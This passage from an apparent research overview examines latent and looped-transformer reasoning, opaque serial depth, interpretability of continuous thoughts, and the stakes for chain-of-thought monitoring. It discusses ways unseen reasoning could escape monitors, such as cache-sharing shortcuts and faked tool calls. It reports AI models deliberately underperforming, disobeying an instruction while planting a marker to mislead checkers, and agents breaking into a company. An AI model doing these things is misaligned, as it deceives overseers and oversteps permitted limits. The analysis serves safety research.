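Reinforcement learning is also only partly sequential when the attempts are ordinary text, because training can process all the positions in a finished attempt together. If an attempt contains raw hidden states and training has to send corrections back through them, this processing becomes sequential too. Yang and colleagues ran into this problem with Switch. The records needed to train on five attempts at once did not fit in their chips' memory, so they left the hidden steps out of the corrections. As a result,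 the rewards never directly shaped the vectors.

Adding noise to the vectors avoids this problem. Butt and colleagues record every noisy vector during an attempt and afterwards treat the vectors as known inputs, as if they were tokens. They report that this takes almost no more computation than ordinary reinforcement learning. Their experiments are therefore a good test of vector reasoning when training it takes little extra computation, and their models still did best when they reasoned in text.

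Growth in reinforcement learning could make a model that reasons in vectors cheaper to train than one that reasons in text. Generating attempts takes up much of the training time, so a model whose reasoning chains are a third as long could make about three times as many attempts on the same chips. Latent-GRPO's chains are short enough for this, if its results hold for larger models. But more reinforcement learning also gives a model more opportunities to learn to cheat, which makes readable reasoning more valuable to the developer.

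### Forecasts of a switch

Fabien Roger's prediction market on whether the first transformative AI systems would primarily use text stood at 47% when Arike wrote his post in 2025. To count as primarily using text, a system has to reason at length and pass its reasoning through something people can understand within a set number of computing steps. The other 53% therefore includes the possibility that such systems won't need long chains of reasoning.

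Another market, created by Leo Gao, gave a 91% chance that the best language models would still be based on transformers by 2026. This is weaker evidence about readable reasoning, since Coconut is a transformer too. Arike ended his post without a confident view but was slightly more optimistic than both markets that developers would stick with transformers.

In the comments, a reader pointed to a third market, on when a company would first publicly release a model that uses neuralese recurrence. The market's estimate at the time was 11 October 2027, about half a year after the breakthrough in *AI 2027*.

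## Looped models and the length of unseen reasoning

Coconut lengthens a model's unseen reasoning by feeding a vector from one position into the next. A looped transformer lengthens it by running some of its layers several times at the same position before it writes a token. Researchers also call this design recurrent depth. A looped model can still write out its reasoning for a monitor to read, but it does more unseen computation between tokens. The amount of extra computation depends on how many layers repeat and how many times.

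### Repeating layers before each token

Take a model with four layers that runs the middle two three times. At each position, the vector goes through the layers in this order:

$$1 \to 2 \to 3 \to 2 \to 3 \to 2 \to 3 \to 4$$

That makes eight steps from four layers. The repeated layers have the same weights each time but receive a different vector, so each loop can build on the last. If layer 3 computes that 36 + 59 is 95, layer 2 can use the 95 on the next loop. In an ordinary four-layer transformer, only layer 4 could still use it.

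After layer 4, the model picks a token, and the next position starts from layer 1 with that token's embedding. Attention can still read earlier positions through a cache. A looped model normally keeps a separate cache for each loop, so layer 2 in the second loop reads what it stored in that same loop at earlier positions. Information therefore only moves forward through the eight steps, and an unwritten chain of reasoning can't be longer than that, however long the text gets. Coconut has no such limit, because each further thought adds another full pass.

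Looped models are also easier to train, because they can still process all the positions of a text together. Here that takes eight steps in a row, no matter how many tokens the text has.

*Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) includes a comparison showing that, when a model runs, extra loops take up no space in the text, while each continuous thought occupies a position. However, each loop adds another full pass through the repeated layers, and *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that the usual practice of keeping a separate cache for each loop makes memory use grow with the number of loops. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, explains that running 22 layers twice takes about as much computation as running 44 different layers once. Reusing the layers saves the memory that the weights of another 22 layers would need.

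### A model with 32 loops

In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) described Huginn, the first looped language model of substantial size. It has 3.5 billion parameters and was trained on about 800 billion tokens. Of its eight layers, two process the input, four repeat, and two turn the result into a token. With 32 loops, the model applies 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers in sequence to produce each token.

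The first loop starts from a vector of random numbers. Every loop also receives the output of the first two layers, which keeps the calculation tied to the text.

During training, the researchers drew the number of loops at random, with an average of 32. Most draws were below the average, but a few were far above it. This taught the model to work at many depths, so a user can choose how many loops it runs. To save memory, the researchers sent corrections back through only the last eight loops.

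Two earlier attempts at the full-size model failed. In the first, the hidden states became the same for every token. In the second, the model learned to ignore the vector from the previous loop, so 32 loops predicted text no better than one. The Huginn team fixed the problem by changing how the model rescales its vectors and making smaller updates. Coconut's training can fail much as the second attempt did, since it also lets a model do well while ignoring its vectors.

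In the successful model, loops clearly mattered. The table gives its accuracy on multiple-choice science questions, where guessing would score 25%:

| Loops | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.9% | 24.1% |
| 4 | 57.2% | 23.0% |
| 8 | 66.1% | 32.5% |
| 16 | 68.4% | 34.4% |
| 32 | 69.9% | 38.2% |

Accuracy on the easier questions rose little after eight loops. On the harder set, it stopped rising after 8 to 12 loops when the prompt contained no worked examples, but with 25 to 50 examples it kept rising until about 32 loops.

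On GSM8K, a test of grade-school maths, Huginn scored 42.1% with 32 loops when its prompt included eight solutions with the steps written out, and 38.1% without them. Under stricter marking, which requires the answer in a set format, it scored 34.8% and 24.9% respectively. Written steps seem to help even a model that can loop, but this comparison doesn't isolate their effect, because the solutions also show the model what an answer should look like, and without them it could still write its own steps. With only one loop, it solved no problems, even with the eight solutions in its prompt.

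To see what the loops contributed, the team trained the same design without repetition on 180 billion tokens. It scored 2.2% on GSM8K, against 10.2% for the looped model at the same point. But the looped model had used much more computing power, and over its full training run it used nearly as much as an ordinary model with 32 billion parameters would have. OLMo 2, an ordinary model with 7 billion parameters trained on five times as much text, scored 66.2%. Geiping and colleagues had shown that a model can learn to use a long unseen chain, but not that looping is a good use of computing power.

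### Why later models loop less

In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) presented Ouro, a pair of models from the Chinese company ByteDance and several universities. Ouro repeats its whole stack of layers four times and was trained on 7.7 trillion tokens, nearly ten times as many as Huginn. Models released in July 2026 loop only twice. One of them is IQuest Research's Loopie, which Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) presented in *Loop the Loopies!*. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many small networks and uses only a few of them for each token, so only 2 billion of its 20 billion parameters are active at a time.

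| Model | Parameters | Stored layers | Loops | Layers in the longest chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 3.5 billion | 8 (4 repeat) | 32 on average | 132 |
| Ouro | 2.6 billion | 48 | 4 | 192 |
| Nanbeige4.2 | 3 billion | 22 | 2 | 44 |
| Loopie | 20 billion | 27 | 2 | 54 |

The number of loops is a poor measure of how much reasoning a model can do unseen. Ouro has an eighth of Huginn's loops but a longer chain, because it repeats 48 layers while Huginn repeats four. Loopie's chain is only slightly longer than that of GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers and doesn't loop.

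Ouro can also stop early. After each loop, a small added network called an exit gate estimates the probability that the model should stop there. Suppose the gate gives 0.2 after the first loop and 0.5 after the second. The chance of having stopped by then is

$$1 - (1 - 0.2)(1 - 0.5) = 0.6$$

If the developer sets the threshold at 0.5, the model takes its answer from the second loop. Without a correction, training pushes the gate towards always using the last loop, so the team added a loss term that rewards spreading its choices across the loops. According to Raschka, the downloadable version of Ouro computes all four loops and then selects one output, so the gate saves no computation there.

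The Ouro team reported that the 2.6-billion-parameter model matches ordinary models with 8 billion parameters on most benchmarks. The team attributed the advantage to how the model uses facts. Looped and ordinary models both stored about two bits of knowledge per parameter, but looping helped on tasks that require combining several facts.

Whether this is a good result depends on whether a developer is short of memory or computing power. Gao and colleagues argue that a model that runs all its layers four times should be compared with an ordinary model four times as large, because the two take about the same computing power to train. For Ouro, that means a model with 10.4 billion parameters. A looped model that only matches one with 8 billion saves memory but not computing power, though the comparison is rough because the models were also trained on different data.

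By the same rule, Gao and colleagues would compare Huginn with a model of 112 billion parameters. That comparison is too harsh, because only 1.5 billion of Huginn's parameters are in the part that repeats. Thirty-two loops of those, plus the rest of the model, come to about 50 billion, the same figure Geiping and colleagues give for running the model.

Loopie was an attempt to beat an ordinary model given the same amount of training data and about the same training time. It runs each layer twice before moving to the next. The team compared it with a 48-layer mixture-of-experts model that has 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, and trained both on 800 billion tokens. Loopie was behind at first, passed the larger model after about 600 billion tokens and stayed ahead on the average of eight benchmarks.

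But Gao and colleagues matched the models on training time rather than on the amount of calculation. They estimate that Loopie does about 42% more calculation per token in its layers. Because it stores fewer layers, it needs less memory during training, so each chip can process twice as many texts at once and finish the extra work in the same time. This helps developers whose chips are short of memory, but it doesn't show that a repeated layer is as useful as a new one.

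The team stopped at two loops because further loops helped less. In small models trained on 250 billion tokens, it compared repeating every layer with adding the same number of new layers, and repetition compared most favorably at two loops. Nanbeige's developers reached a similar conclusion. Raschka reports that a third pass improved their model slightly but made training slower and less stable.

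*Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) describes the diminishing returns with a formula. If a model has $N$ parameters, of which $N_{\text{loop}}$ are in the repeated layers, then running those layers $R$ times makes it perform like an ordinary model with

$$N_{\text{eff}}(R) = N + \kappa_1 N_{\text{loop}}\left(1 - e^{-(R-1)/\kappa_2}\right)$$

parameters. The constants $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ come from fitting the formula to experiments. The gain can never exceed $\kappa_1 N_{\text{loop}}$, and $\kappa_2$ determines how soon it levels off. If $\kappa_2$ were 1, for instance, the second pass would provide 63% of the possible gain, the third another 23% and the fourth 9%. The cost would rise by the same amount each time.

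This explains why a developer training a large model would choose few loops. A company spending most of its budget on training will want the cheapest way to reach a given score. Using 32 loops made sense for Huginn because its developers wanted to find out whether a model could think for longer when it had more time.

The best number of loops could still change. *Looping Beyond Twice* (2026) describes a way to use more loops in mixture-of-experts models, tested on models of up to 1.7 billion parameters. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) tested up to 32 loops in models of at most 500 million parameters. Its results got sharply worse with more loops when attention and the MLP were looped separately, but not when whole layers were looped, so some early failures may have been due to design. It also found diminishing returns from adding loops. These models are far smaller than those people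 use for difficult work, and neither paper shows what would happen at that size.

### Counting the hidden steps

A looped model reasons in both words and vectors, which makes the two hard to separate. One way to distinguish them is by serial depth, the longest chain of dependent computing steps a model can take before a result has to pass through a readable token.

For his prediction market on reasoning in text, Fabien Roger set the limit at 100,000 serial operations. Whatever breaks up the chain has to consist mostly of words or pieces of words that at least some people can make sense of, but it doesn't have to be faithful. Arike, in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026), reports Roger's estimate that one forward pass of GPT-3 involves about 400 serial operations. A model of that depth could therefore loop

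$$\frac{100{,}000}{400} = 250$$

times per token before it crossed the line. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so Roger's estimate works out at roughly four operations per layer. At that rate Ouro's 192 layers come to about 800 operations, less than 1% of the limit.

The answer depends heavily on what counts as an operation. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) gives a stricter definition, in which each operation acts on at most two numbers. Adding eight numbers, for example, takes three steps, because one can add four pairs at once, then two pairs of results, then the last pair. Most of the work in a transformer is adding up thousands of terms at a time, so a single layer takes many steps.

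They then mark the points that people can read, usually the tokens, and look for the longest path that avoids them. The official measure uses the shallowest circuit that computes the same thing, but finding that circuit is impractical, so they calculate upper limits. For Google's Gemma 3 models, these limits range from 4,490 steps for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give a shortcut for ordinary transformers. With $L$ layers, vectors of $d$ numbers and a text of $S$ tokens, the depth is roughly

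$$L \times \left(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17\right)$$

The half-brackets mean rounding up. GPT-3 has vectors of 12,288 numbers and reads at most 2,048 tokens, so its depth is about 96 × (56 + 11 + 17) = 8,064, twenty times Roger's figure for the same model. Under this count, his limit of 100,000 would let GPT-3 loop only 12 times. Roger chose the limit with the coarser count in mind, so his criterion allows 250 loops, but a limit on serial operations is of little use unless everyone counts them the same way.

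The formal count is more useful for comparing designs:

| Design | What the longest unseen chain grows with |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | Layers, and very slowly with the length of the text |
| Looped transformer | Layers times loops |
| Recurrent network that writes tokens | Layers plus the length of the text |
| Continuous thoughts, as in Coconut | Layers times thoughts |
| Memory made of vectors that lasts between tasks | No fixed limit |

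Sheffield and colleagues, at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found no depth above 17,000 in openly available models that reason in words, and depth has grown slowly in recent years. A Coconut model that took 1,000 thoughts would be 1,000 times as deep as a single forward pass. They think even a doubling of depth matters for looped models, because it would equal years of growth in ordinary models.

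They also had to define "readable". Under their rules, a model's tokens qualify if the model first learned to use them by imitating material that people understand, nobody has added symbols or vectors that lack a meaning people understand, and nobody has retrained the model to treat the tokens as a code for something else. A developer can check all of this before training starts.

However, the measure does not account for what happens to the text afterwards. If reinforcement learning turns a model's written reasoning into gibberish, as Kokotajlo predicted, the model's measured depth stays the same. The measured depth can also be too high. Sheffield and colleagues consider the large figure for DeepSeek-V4-Pro a flaw in their definition, because it comes from long chains of operations that do very little.

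### A shortcut through the cache

The limit on a looped model's depth depends on each loop having its own cache. Geiping and colleagues found that Huginn could work without separate caches. They tested it with room for only four loops, so the fifth loop overwrote what the first had stored, the sixth overwrote the second, and so on. The model scored 5.86 on a test of conversation, compared with 5.63 in its standard form. Nanbeige's developers also tried sharing a cache between loops, but their model got worse, so they released it with separate caches.

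A forum user called MBaert pointed out in *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability* (2026) that when loops share cache slots, the depth of unseen reasoning can grow from one token to the next. Suppose that a model loops ten times and its cache has room for five loops. When the next token begins its first loop, it reads from a slot that the previous token filled on its sixth loop. It therefore starts with a result that took six loops to produce, and can build on that result before passing it on.

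Each token can add five loops to the chain in this way, so 1,000 tokens could produce a chain of about 5,000 loops. The written tokens could be filler while the reasoning passed through the cache. Sheffield and colleagues agree that in this variant, depth would grow with the length of the text.

Geiping and colleagues also tried starting each token's loops from the last vector of the previous token instead of from random numbers. This opens a similar path from one position to the next, and the model needed one or two fewer loops to settle on an answer. Changes that look like ordinary efficiency improvements can therefore turn a looped design into something like Coconut. However, Huginn was trained without either change, so its training never rewarded it for using them to carry a long argument. Researchers have yet to test whether a model would learn to do so if trained that way.

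### Does a limit on depth help?

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, doubts that such ceilings offer much protection. Arike quotes him predicting that OpenAI would defend looped transformers by saying that they still write a token every so often, with only a low-depth calculation in between. Irving had been asking experts on circuit complexity, which studies what shallow circuits can compute, about this kind of argument, and so far they had told him that a limit on depth is useful only if it is very low. He called a limit in the hundreds a "fake bound". Arike takes him to mean hundreds of layers, since existing models already exceed a hundred operations.

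His objection is consistent with the theorems, which show that shallow circuits cannot solve certain problems once the input is long enough. "Shallow" often means that the depth grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, which is about 20 for an input of a million tokens. A real model is much deeper than this, and the theorems don't specify the input length at which a model with 100 layers would fail. They give a good reason to expect that some reasoning must appear in the text, but they can't rule out that a particular plan, such as one for deceiving a monitor, would fit into the layers.

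*Think Fast* (2026), by Arike and several other researchers, more directly estimates what models can do without written reasoning. It measures the length of the tasks they can complete this way by how long those tasks take a person. In tests on open models, about 1.3 times as many layers was enough to double that length. If that held generally, a model with twice the layers could complete tasks about six times as long without written reasoning.

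Arike warns that the experiments had several confounding factors and that he and his co-authors aren't very confident in the number. For example, deeper models usually have more parameters, which makes it hard to tell what the extra layers contributed. He also presumes that loops would help less than new layers, because they reuse the same weights. The results from Loopie and Nanbeige suggest the same, although those tests measured general ability, not unwritten reasoning.

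MBaert ran an informal test of unwritten reasoning that comes closer to measuring serial depth alone. Each problem is a random chain of small calculations on four variables, such as "b = b - d", and the model has to reply with only the final number. The chains that OpenAI's Astra solved half the time were about four times as long as those of the next best OpenAI model, and seven times as long as GPT-4's. MBaert later found that Astra could guess some results without doing every step. On two new versions that removed the most obvious shortcuts, it still did about three times as well as the other models. OpenAI doesn't publish its models' layer counts, so the test can't separate the effect of depth from that of better training.

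Doing more arithmetic unseen is different from deceiving a monitor. SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can complete a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. Joey Yudelson roughly estimated that a model would need six to eight times as many layers to double its ability to escape detection in these tests. By the 1.3 estimate, the same increase would multiply the length of the tasks it can do without writing by more than a hundred. Yudelson based his figure on the research into unwritten tasks, so the doubts about that research also apply to his figure.

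A model might not need to hide a whole plan in its layers, either. Arike changed his mind about this after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. The agents faked tool calls, which are requests a model makes to run a program and get back the result. A model that can do this reliably could do only the first part of its planning in its layers and move the rest to places that a monitor doesn't check. Arike doesn't think twice the depth of GPT-4 is enough to devise a robust way of doing that, but he thinks ten or twenty times might be.

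## Whether reasoning in vectors can be read

People fear a switch to reasoning in vectors because they assume nobody can read them. Researchers can partly test this assumption by recording every number a model computes and trying to work out what the numbers represent. They have had some success with small models that solve maths problems.

### Turning a thought back into words

The simplest tool for reading a continuous thought is the model's own output layer. Coconut bypasses this layer in latent mode, but a researcher can still apply it to the thought and list the most likely tokens as a rough translation. Researchers call this technique the logit lens and also use it on hidden states from earlier layers.

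Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) tried decoding continuous thoughts into words in the first version of the Coconut paper, *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. On a word problem whose answer is 3 × 3 × 60 = 540, the first thought decoded to "180" and "9". A person would get one of these numbers first by starting with 3 × 60 or 3 × 3, so the vector seemed to hold the first result of both routes. But this was a single example, and the team noted that continuous thoughts aren't meant to be turned back into words.

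Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, looked for whole solutions in Coconut and CODI models based on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2-1B. They used only GSM8K because the models did almost as well on the logic tasks without their latent thoughts. In one problem, Carmen solves 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe decoded Coconut's thoughts, the top token was 30 at one step, 40 at a later one and 70 at the last. A person would write down the same numbers for the crosswords, the sudokus and the total.

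To check this at scale, they took the ten most likely tokens for each thought and searched backwards from the answer. If the answer is 70 and comes from 30 and 40, the search looks for those two numbers in earlier thoughts, then for the numbers that produce them. With Coconut on GPT-2, it found the dataset's own solution in 54% of correctly answered problems. The figure rose to 65% when they also accepted other valid solutions, and to 93% when the search could take numbers straight from the question.

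For the other three models, the search found a solution for 65% to 71% of correct answers when it could use numbers from the question, but for only 8% to 17% when it couldn't. Those models' vectors mostly contain results, not the numbers used to calculate them, perhaps because the models can get those numbers from the question. To check how often the search would succeed by chance, the researchers also searched for solutions to five unrelated problems each time. They found at least one in only 2% to 8% of cases.

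This method works only if someone already knows the solution, whereas a monitor has to find out what the model is doing. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore also tried working forwards. They guessed which calculation might have produced the number in each thought, then changed one of that calculation's inputs. If a thought represents 10 × 3, changing the time per crossword from 10 minutes to 11 should turn its 30 into 33. They made three such changes for each step and counted a solution as verified if every step passed.

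With Coconut on GPT-2, the researchers verified a solution for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass one of three checks, and for 67% when it had to pass all three. The rate for wrong answers was up to 62 percentage points lower. A developer could use that difference to spot answers that are probably wrong, but it also means the method works less well when the model is wrong, which is when people most need an explanation.

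### Changing a thought and watching the answer

A number that researchers can decode from a model's vectors may still play no part in its answer. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* applied the logit lens to a GPT-2 model trained with Coconut's curriculum, but with pause tokens in place of continuous thoughts. Pause tokens carry nothing from one step to the next, yet correct intermediate results showed up above them more often than in CODI's thoughts. Removing the pause tokens lowered the model's accuracy on GSM8K only from 26.4% to 21.4%, so the model mostly didn't need those results.

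Continuous thoughts mattered more. Without them, Coconut's accuracy fell from 35.7% to 7.7% and CODI's from 41.8% to 25.6%. The paper also ran each model on one problem, then on a second with a different answer, and copied hidden states from the first run into the second. Copying all the thoughts together moved Coconut and CODI towards the first answer more strongly than copying any other group of positions did. Copying a single thought had little effect.

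In *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?* (December 2025), Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues traced intermediate results to particular thoughts. They trained Llama 3.2-1B with CODI and gave it problems such as finding the final size of a team that has 3 members and recruits 5 more, after which each member recruits 2 people. The solution takes three steps: 3 + 5 = 8, 8 × 2 = 16, and 8 + 16 = 24. Using the logit lens, they found the 8 in the third of the model's six thoughts and the 16 in the fifth.

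They then replaced individual thoughts with averages taken from other problems. Accuracy stayed the same when those problems had the same intermediate results. When the results differed, replacing the third or fifth thought lowered accuracy, but replacing any other did not. The model also gave the answer implied by the new number much more often when they replaced the fifth thought with one of these averages than when they replaced it with a random vector. Replacing the 16 with 20, for example, should change the answer from 24 to 28. The model still often kept its original answer, because it could work out part of the problem from the question.

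To rule that out, the researchers blurred the numbers in the question by averaging the model's hidden states over 50 versions of each problem. The model then got almost every problem wrong. Putting the original thoughts back raised accuracy to about 20%, compared with 55% on intact questions. Thoughts from other problems with the same two intermediate results worked just as well, so the thoughts seem to have contributed mostly those results.

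The causal study by Li and colleagues, from February 2026, tested Coconut and CODI on GPT-2, a 1-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen3-4B. Setting a single thought to zero sometimes changed the answer. Li and colleagues also made the models answer early. On CommonsenseQA, the models needed only the first few thoughts for most of the questions they could solve. On GSM8K, the number of questions they could solve kept rising with more thoughts, in several cases up to the sixth.

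They also asked when a model makes up its mind. They took yes-or-no questions on which a model sometimes answered yes and sometimes no, and measured how much support the less likely answer had after each thought:

$$SS(t) = \min\left(p_{\text{yes}}(t),\; p_{\text{no}}(t)\right)$$

When the researchers scored the two answers in a fixed sentence, uncertainty between them was low from the start, as if the model had already decided. When they placed the thought in a separate, hand-written prompt and read off the next word, both answers kept considerable support until the last thought. The same vectors therefore look decided or undecided depending on the method used to read them, which is a serious problem for a monitor trying to find out whether a model has settled on a plan.

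### How far the results carry

These models have at most 4 billion parameters and learned from written solutions, which may be why their thoughts resemble written steps. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that their results may be an artefact of that training. Cywinski and colleagues think a model trained purely by reinforcement learning, with no written reasoning to imitate, might develop more alien thoughts.

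A small follow-up on CODI, *Latent reasoning sprint 1*, supports this explanation. It used a tuned lens, which adds a trained translator in front of the output layer. Translators trained on ordinary text worked better on CODI's thoughts than translators trained on the thoughts themselves, which suggests the thoughts stay close to the model's representations of text. That makes CODI easier to study, but a poor guide to models whose thoughts are less like text.

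Even within these limits, decoding sometimes fails. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe moved from GPT-2 to Llama 3.2-1B, the share of Coconut's solutions that they could verify dropped by up to 49 percentage points, though CODI's changed by no more than 8. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) gave CODI problems in which each step depends on the one before. The thoughts held every intermediate result on short problems but only some late results on longer ones, and the pattern disappeared on the hardest. The model may have been using shortcuts on those problems, so an unreadable thought doesn't necessarily contain hidden reasoning, but a monitor would have trouble telling whether it does.

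Maths also suits the logit lens unusually well, because "180" is a single token and researchers know which numbers to look for. If o1 had reasoned in vectors, its monitor would have needed to find a thought like "I have no references, but the user expects some". No single token expresses that, and the ten most likely tokens might include "references" whether the model planned to invent some or admit it had none.

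### Describing vectors in sentences

In May 2026, Anthropic published a method that describes a model's hidden states in whole sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two language models as a pair. The verbalizer receives a hidden state from the model under study and writes a description of it. The reconstructor is trained to rebuild the hidden state from that description alone. Both start as copies of the model under study, with the reconstructor cut off at the layer the hidden state came from.

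If $h$ is the original vector, $z$ the description and $AR(z)$ the rebuilt vector, training reduces the average squared distance between the two vectors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - AR(z)\rVert^2\right]$$

The reconstructor learns directly from its errors, while the verbalizer learns through reinforcement, with more reward the closer the rebuilt vector is to the original. At first the verbalizer's descriptions were nonsense because it had never received a hidden state as input, so the team started by training it on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text leading up to each vector.

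The team measured success against always guessing the average vector $\bar{h}$:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2\right]}$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 1 and the constant guess scores 0. The pair typically scored 0.3 to 0.4 after learning from the summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of training.

A description can score well and still be false, because the reward doesn't depend on whether it is true. In principle, the two models could use "carrot" to mean tax law and still reconstruct the vectors accurately. Starting from summaries and penalising large departures from their style keeps the text readable but doesn't check its accuracy. The verbalizer may also falsely claim that a passage about a historical dynasty mentions a particular king. If the vector mainly represents the dynasty, the king's name would still help the reconstructor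 produce nearly the right vector, so the description could score well. At a score of 0.7, the rebuilt vectors still miss 30% of the variation in the originals, so the description could leave out something important.

According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, the descriptions get general topics right about 64% of the time and specific details such as quotes or numbers only 24% of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes and for claims that recur across neighbouring tokens, since these are more likely to be true, and then check them in other ways.

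One check was to edit a description and see whether the model's behaviour changed. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and according to the description, it was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The team replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" throughout the description, changed related words to match, and used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors. They then added the difference between the vectors to the model's hidden state. When they added enough of it, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. This worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, but it shows that the description captured something the model used.

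The method also found problems that the model's text didn't mention. In one test, Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer who was having an affair planned to shut it down. It declined to blackmail him and gave ethical reasons, but the descriptions of its vectors included the phrase "safety evaluation context". In 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of the descriptions mentioned being tested, while the model's text hardly mentioned it in most of them. Nobody can observe what the model believed, but the descriptions mentioned tests more often on evaluations than on real conversations, and less often after the team made the evaluations more realistic, as they should if the method works.

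In a harder trial, AI agents had to find out what was wrong with a model that researchers had deliberately trained to tailor its answers to its reward model, the program that scores answers during training. The Decoder reports that agents with the new method failed in most runs but identified the cause in 12% of them, even without access to the training data. Agents that could only talk to the model, or that used an older tool for breaking vectors into recognisable features, almost never identified it.

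All these tests involved models that reason in text. The method would probably be harder to apply to continuous thoughts, because the verbalizer first learns from summaries of text that the model has read, and a chain of continuous thoughts has no such text beyond the question. The researchers could also check the passage to see that the king was invented. If a description of a continuous thought named the wrong person, they would have no passage to compare it with.

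### Could vectors be easier to read than text?

*Latent reasoning models might be a good thing?* argues that very large models might be easier to understand if they reasoned in vectors, though its author thought this main point was about 80% likely to be false. The argument starts by assuming that readable reasoning won't last. A model uses the same weights to write its reasoning and its answers, so training that changes the answers also changes the reasoning, even if nobody intends it. After enough training, the written reasoning also becomes a private language that people can't read.

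People would then have to interpret either a string of strange tokens that depend on one another or a single vector that holds a complete thought. The author expects the vector to be easier to interpret, especially with tools that put vectors into words. Continuous thoughts also look so different from answers that training on the answers might affect them less. The author suggests strengthening this effect by giving a model separate weights for thinking and writing.

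The author considers the step from "one vector" to "one thought" the weakest, because a vector may mix several ideas. One reader doubted that latent reasoning compresses a thought into a single vector. Another argued that written tokens force a model to pass through states that people can understand, and that without those tokens its reasoning could become hopelessly tangled. But the same reader thought that 99% of a model's reasoning already happens between its layers, so researchers would have to learn to read vectors either way.

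CODI partly supports the author, because two of its thoughts each held one intermediate result. But Li and colleagues found that early thoughts often act directly on the last one, so reading each vector by itself would miss part of the reasoning. The argument also compares vectors with text that has already become unreadable. A developer who switches to vectors while the text is still readable would lose that readable text sooner.

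### When the text fails

Written reasoning already shows some signs of this. In a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, models such as OpenAI's o3 used words like "marinade", "overshadow" and "watchers" far more often than normal in their reasoning, according to The Decoder. The words had several meanings that were hard to determine. In Google DeepMind's tests from the same year, five reasoning models scored at least 97% for legibility, which suggests that most written reasoning was still easy to follow.

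The text in the study also remained useful. One model listed all ten correct answers to a test in its reasoning, then submitted only five and deliberately made two of those wrong. Without the reasoning, this would have looked like a poor result. The researchers could also change the models' behavior by editing the text. The models took more covert actions when the researchers removed remarks about being tested, and fewer when the researchers added them. Finding and deleting a sentence is easy, whereas Cywinski and colleagues first had to work out which of six vectors held the number they wanted to change.

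Sometimes the vectors reveal more than the text. In one task, Anthropic told Claude Mythos Preview, another of its models, not to use macros or Python scripts. The model used Python anyway and added a variable named "No_macro_used", set to "True". Its written reasoning didn't mention anyone checking its work, but according to the descriptions of its vectors, the variable was a marker meant for possible checkers. Anthropic could compare the two because the model reasons in text. If the model reasoned in vectors instead, Anthropic would still have the descriptions but no written reasoning to compare them with.

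The descriptions are also much harder to use on a large scale, because they take a lot of computing power and each covers only one layer. OpenAI's deception monitor read about 100,000 chains of thought and flagged only 180. If a tool for describing vectors wrongly reported deception in 1% of 100,000 cases, it would raise 1,000 false alarms, and investigators would have no written reasoning to help them sort the real cases from the rest.

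## OpenAI's Astra and the report of recurrent depth

Until September 2026, people who worried about hidden reasoning could cite only forecasts and research models much smaller than the ones people use for difficult work. On 1 September, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI had built its next flagship model, Astra, with recurrent depth, meaning it runs some of its layers more than once before it writes a token. According to Hashim, the claim came from an anonymous source "with knowledge of Astra's development".

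The article claimed that the technique "obscures some or all of the AI's reasoning", but that OpenAI was limiting its use to keep the chain of thought legible. It also compared the design to Huginn's, which averages 32 loops per token, so readers who knew that figure had reason to expect a drastic change.

### Alarm and reply

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Kokotajlo, whose *AI 2027* had imagined a breakthrough of this kind, responded with expletives. In *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, Kahn (2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, as saying the company seemed to be crossing "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, pointed out that investigators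 had relied on the agents' chains of thought to work out how the agents had attacked Hugging Face in July.

Others worried less about Astra than about the models that would follow it. In *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, Arike lists Redwood's Buck Shlegeris among several people who feared that OpenAI had started a race towards ever more recurrent models. Experts who spoke to Kahn also feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning.

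Within hours, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that he wanted to prevent a race "kicked off by confused reporting". He said the depth of computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He also called chain-of-thought monitoring fragile and said it was getting worse "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes", which he promised to explain. Three colleagues, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Micah Carroll, soon made similar statements.

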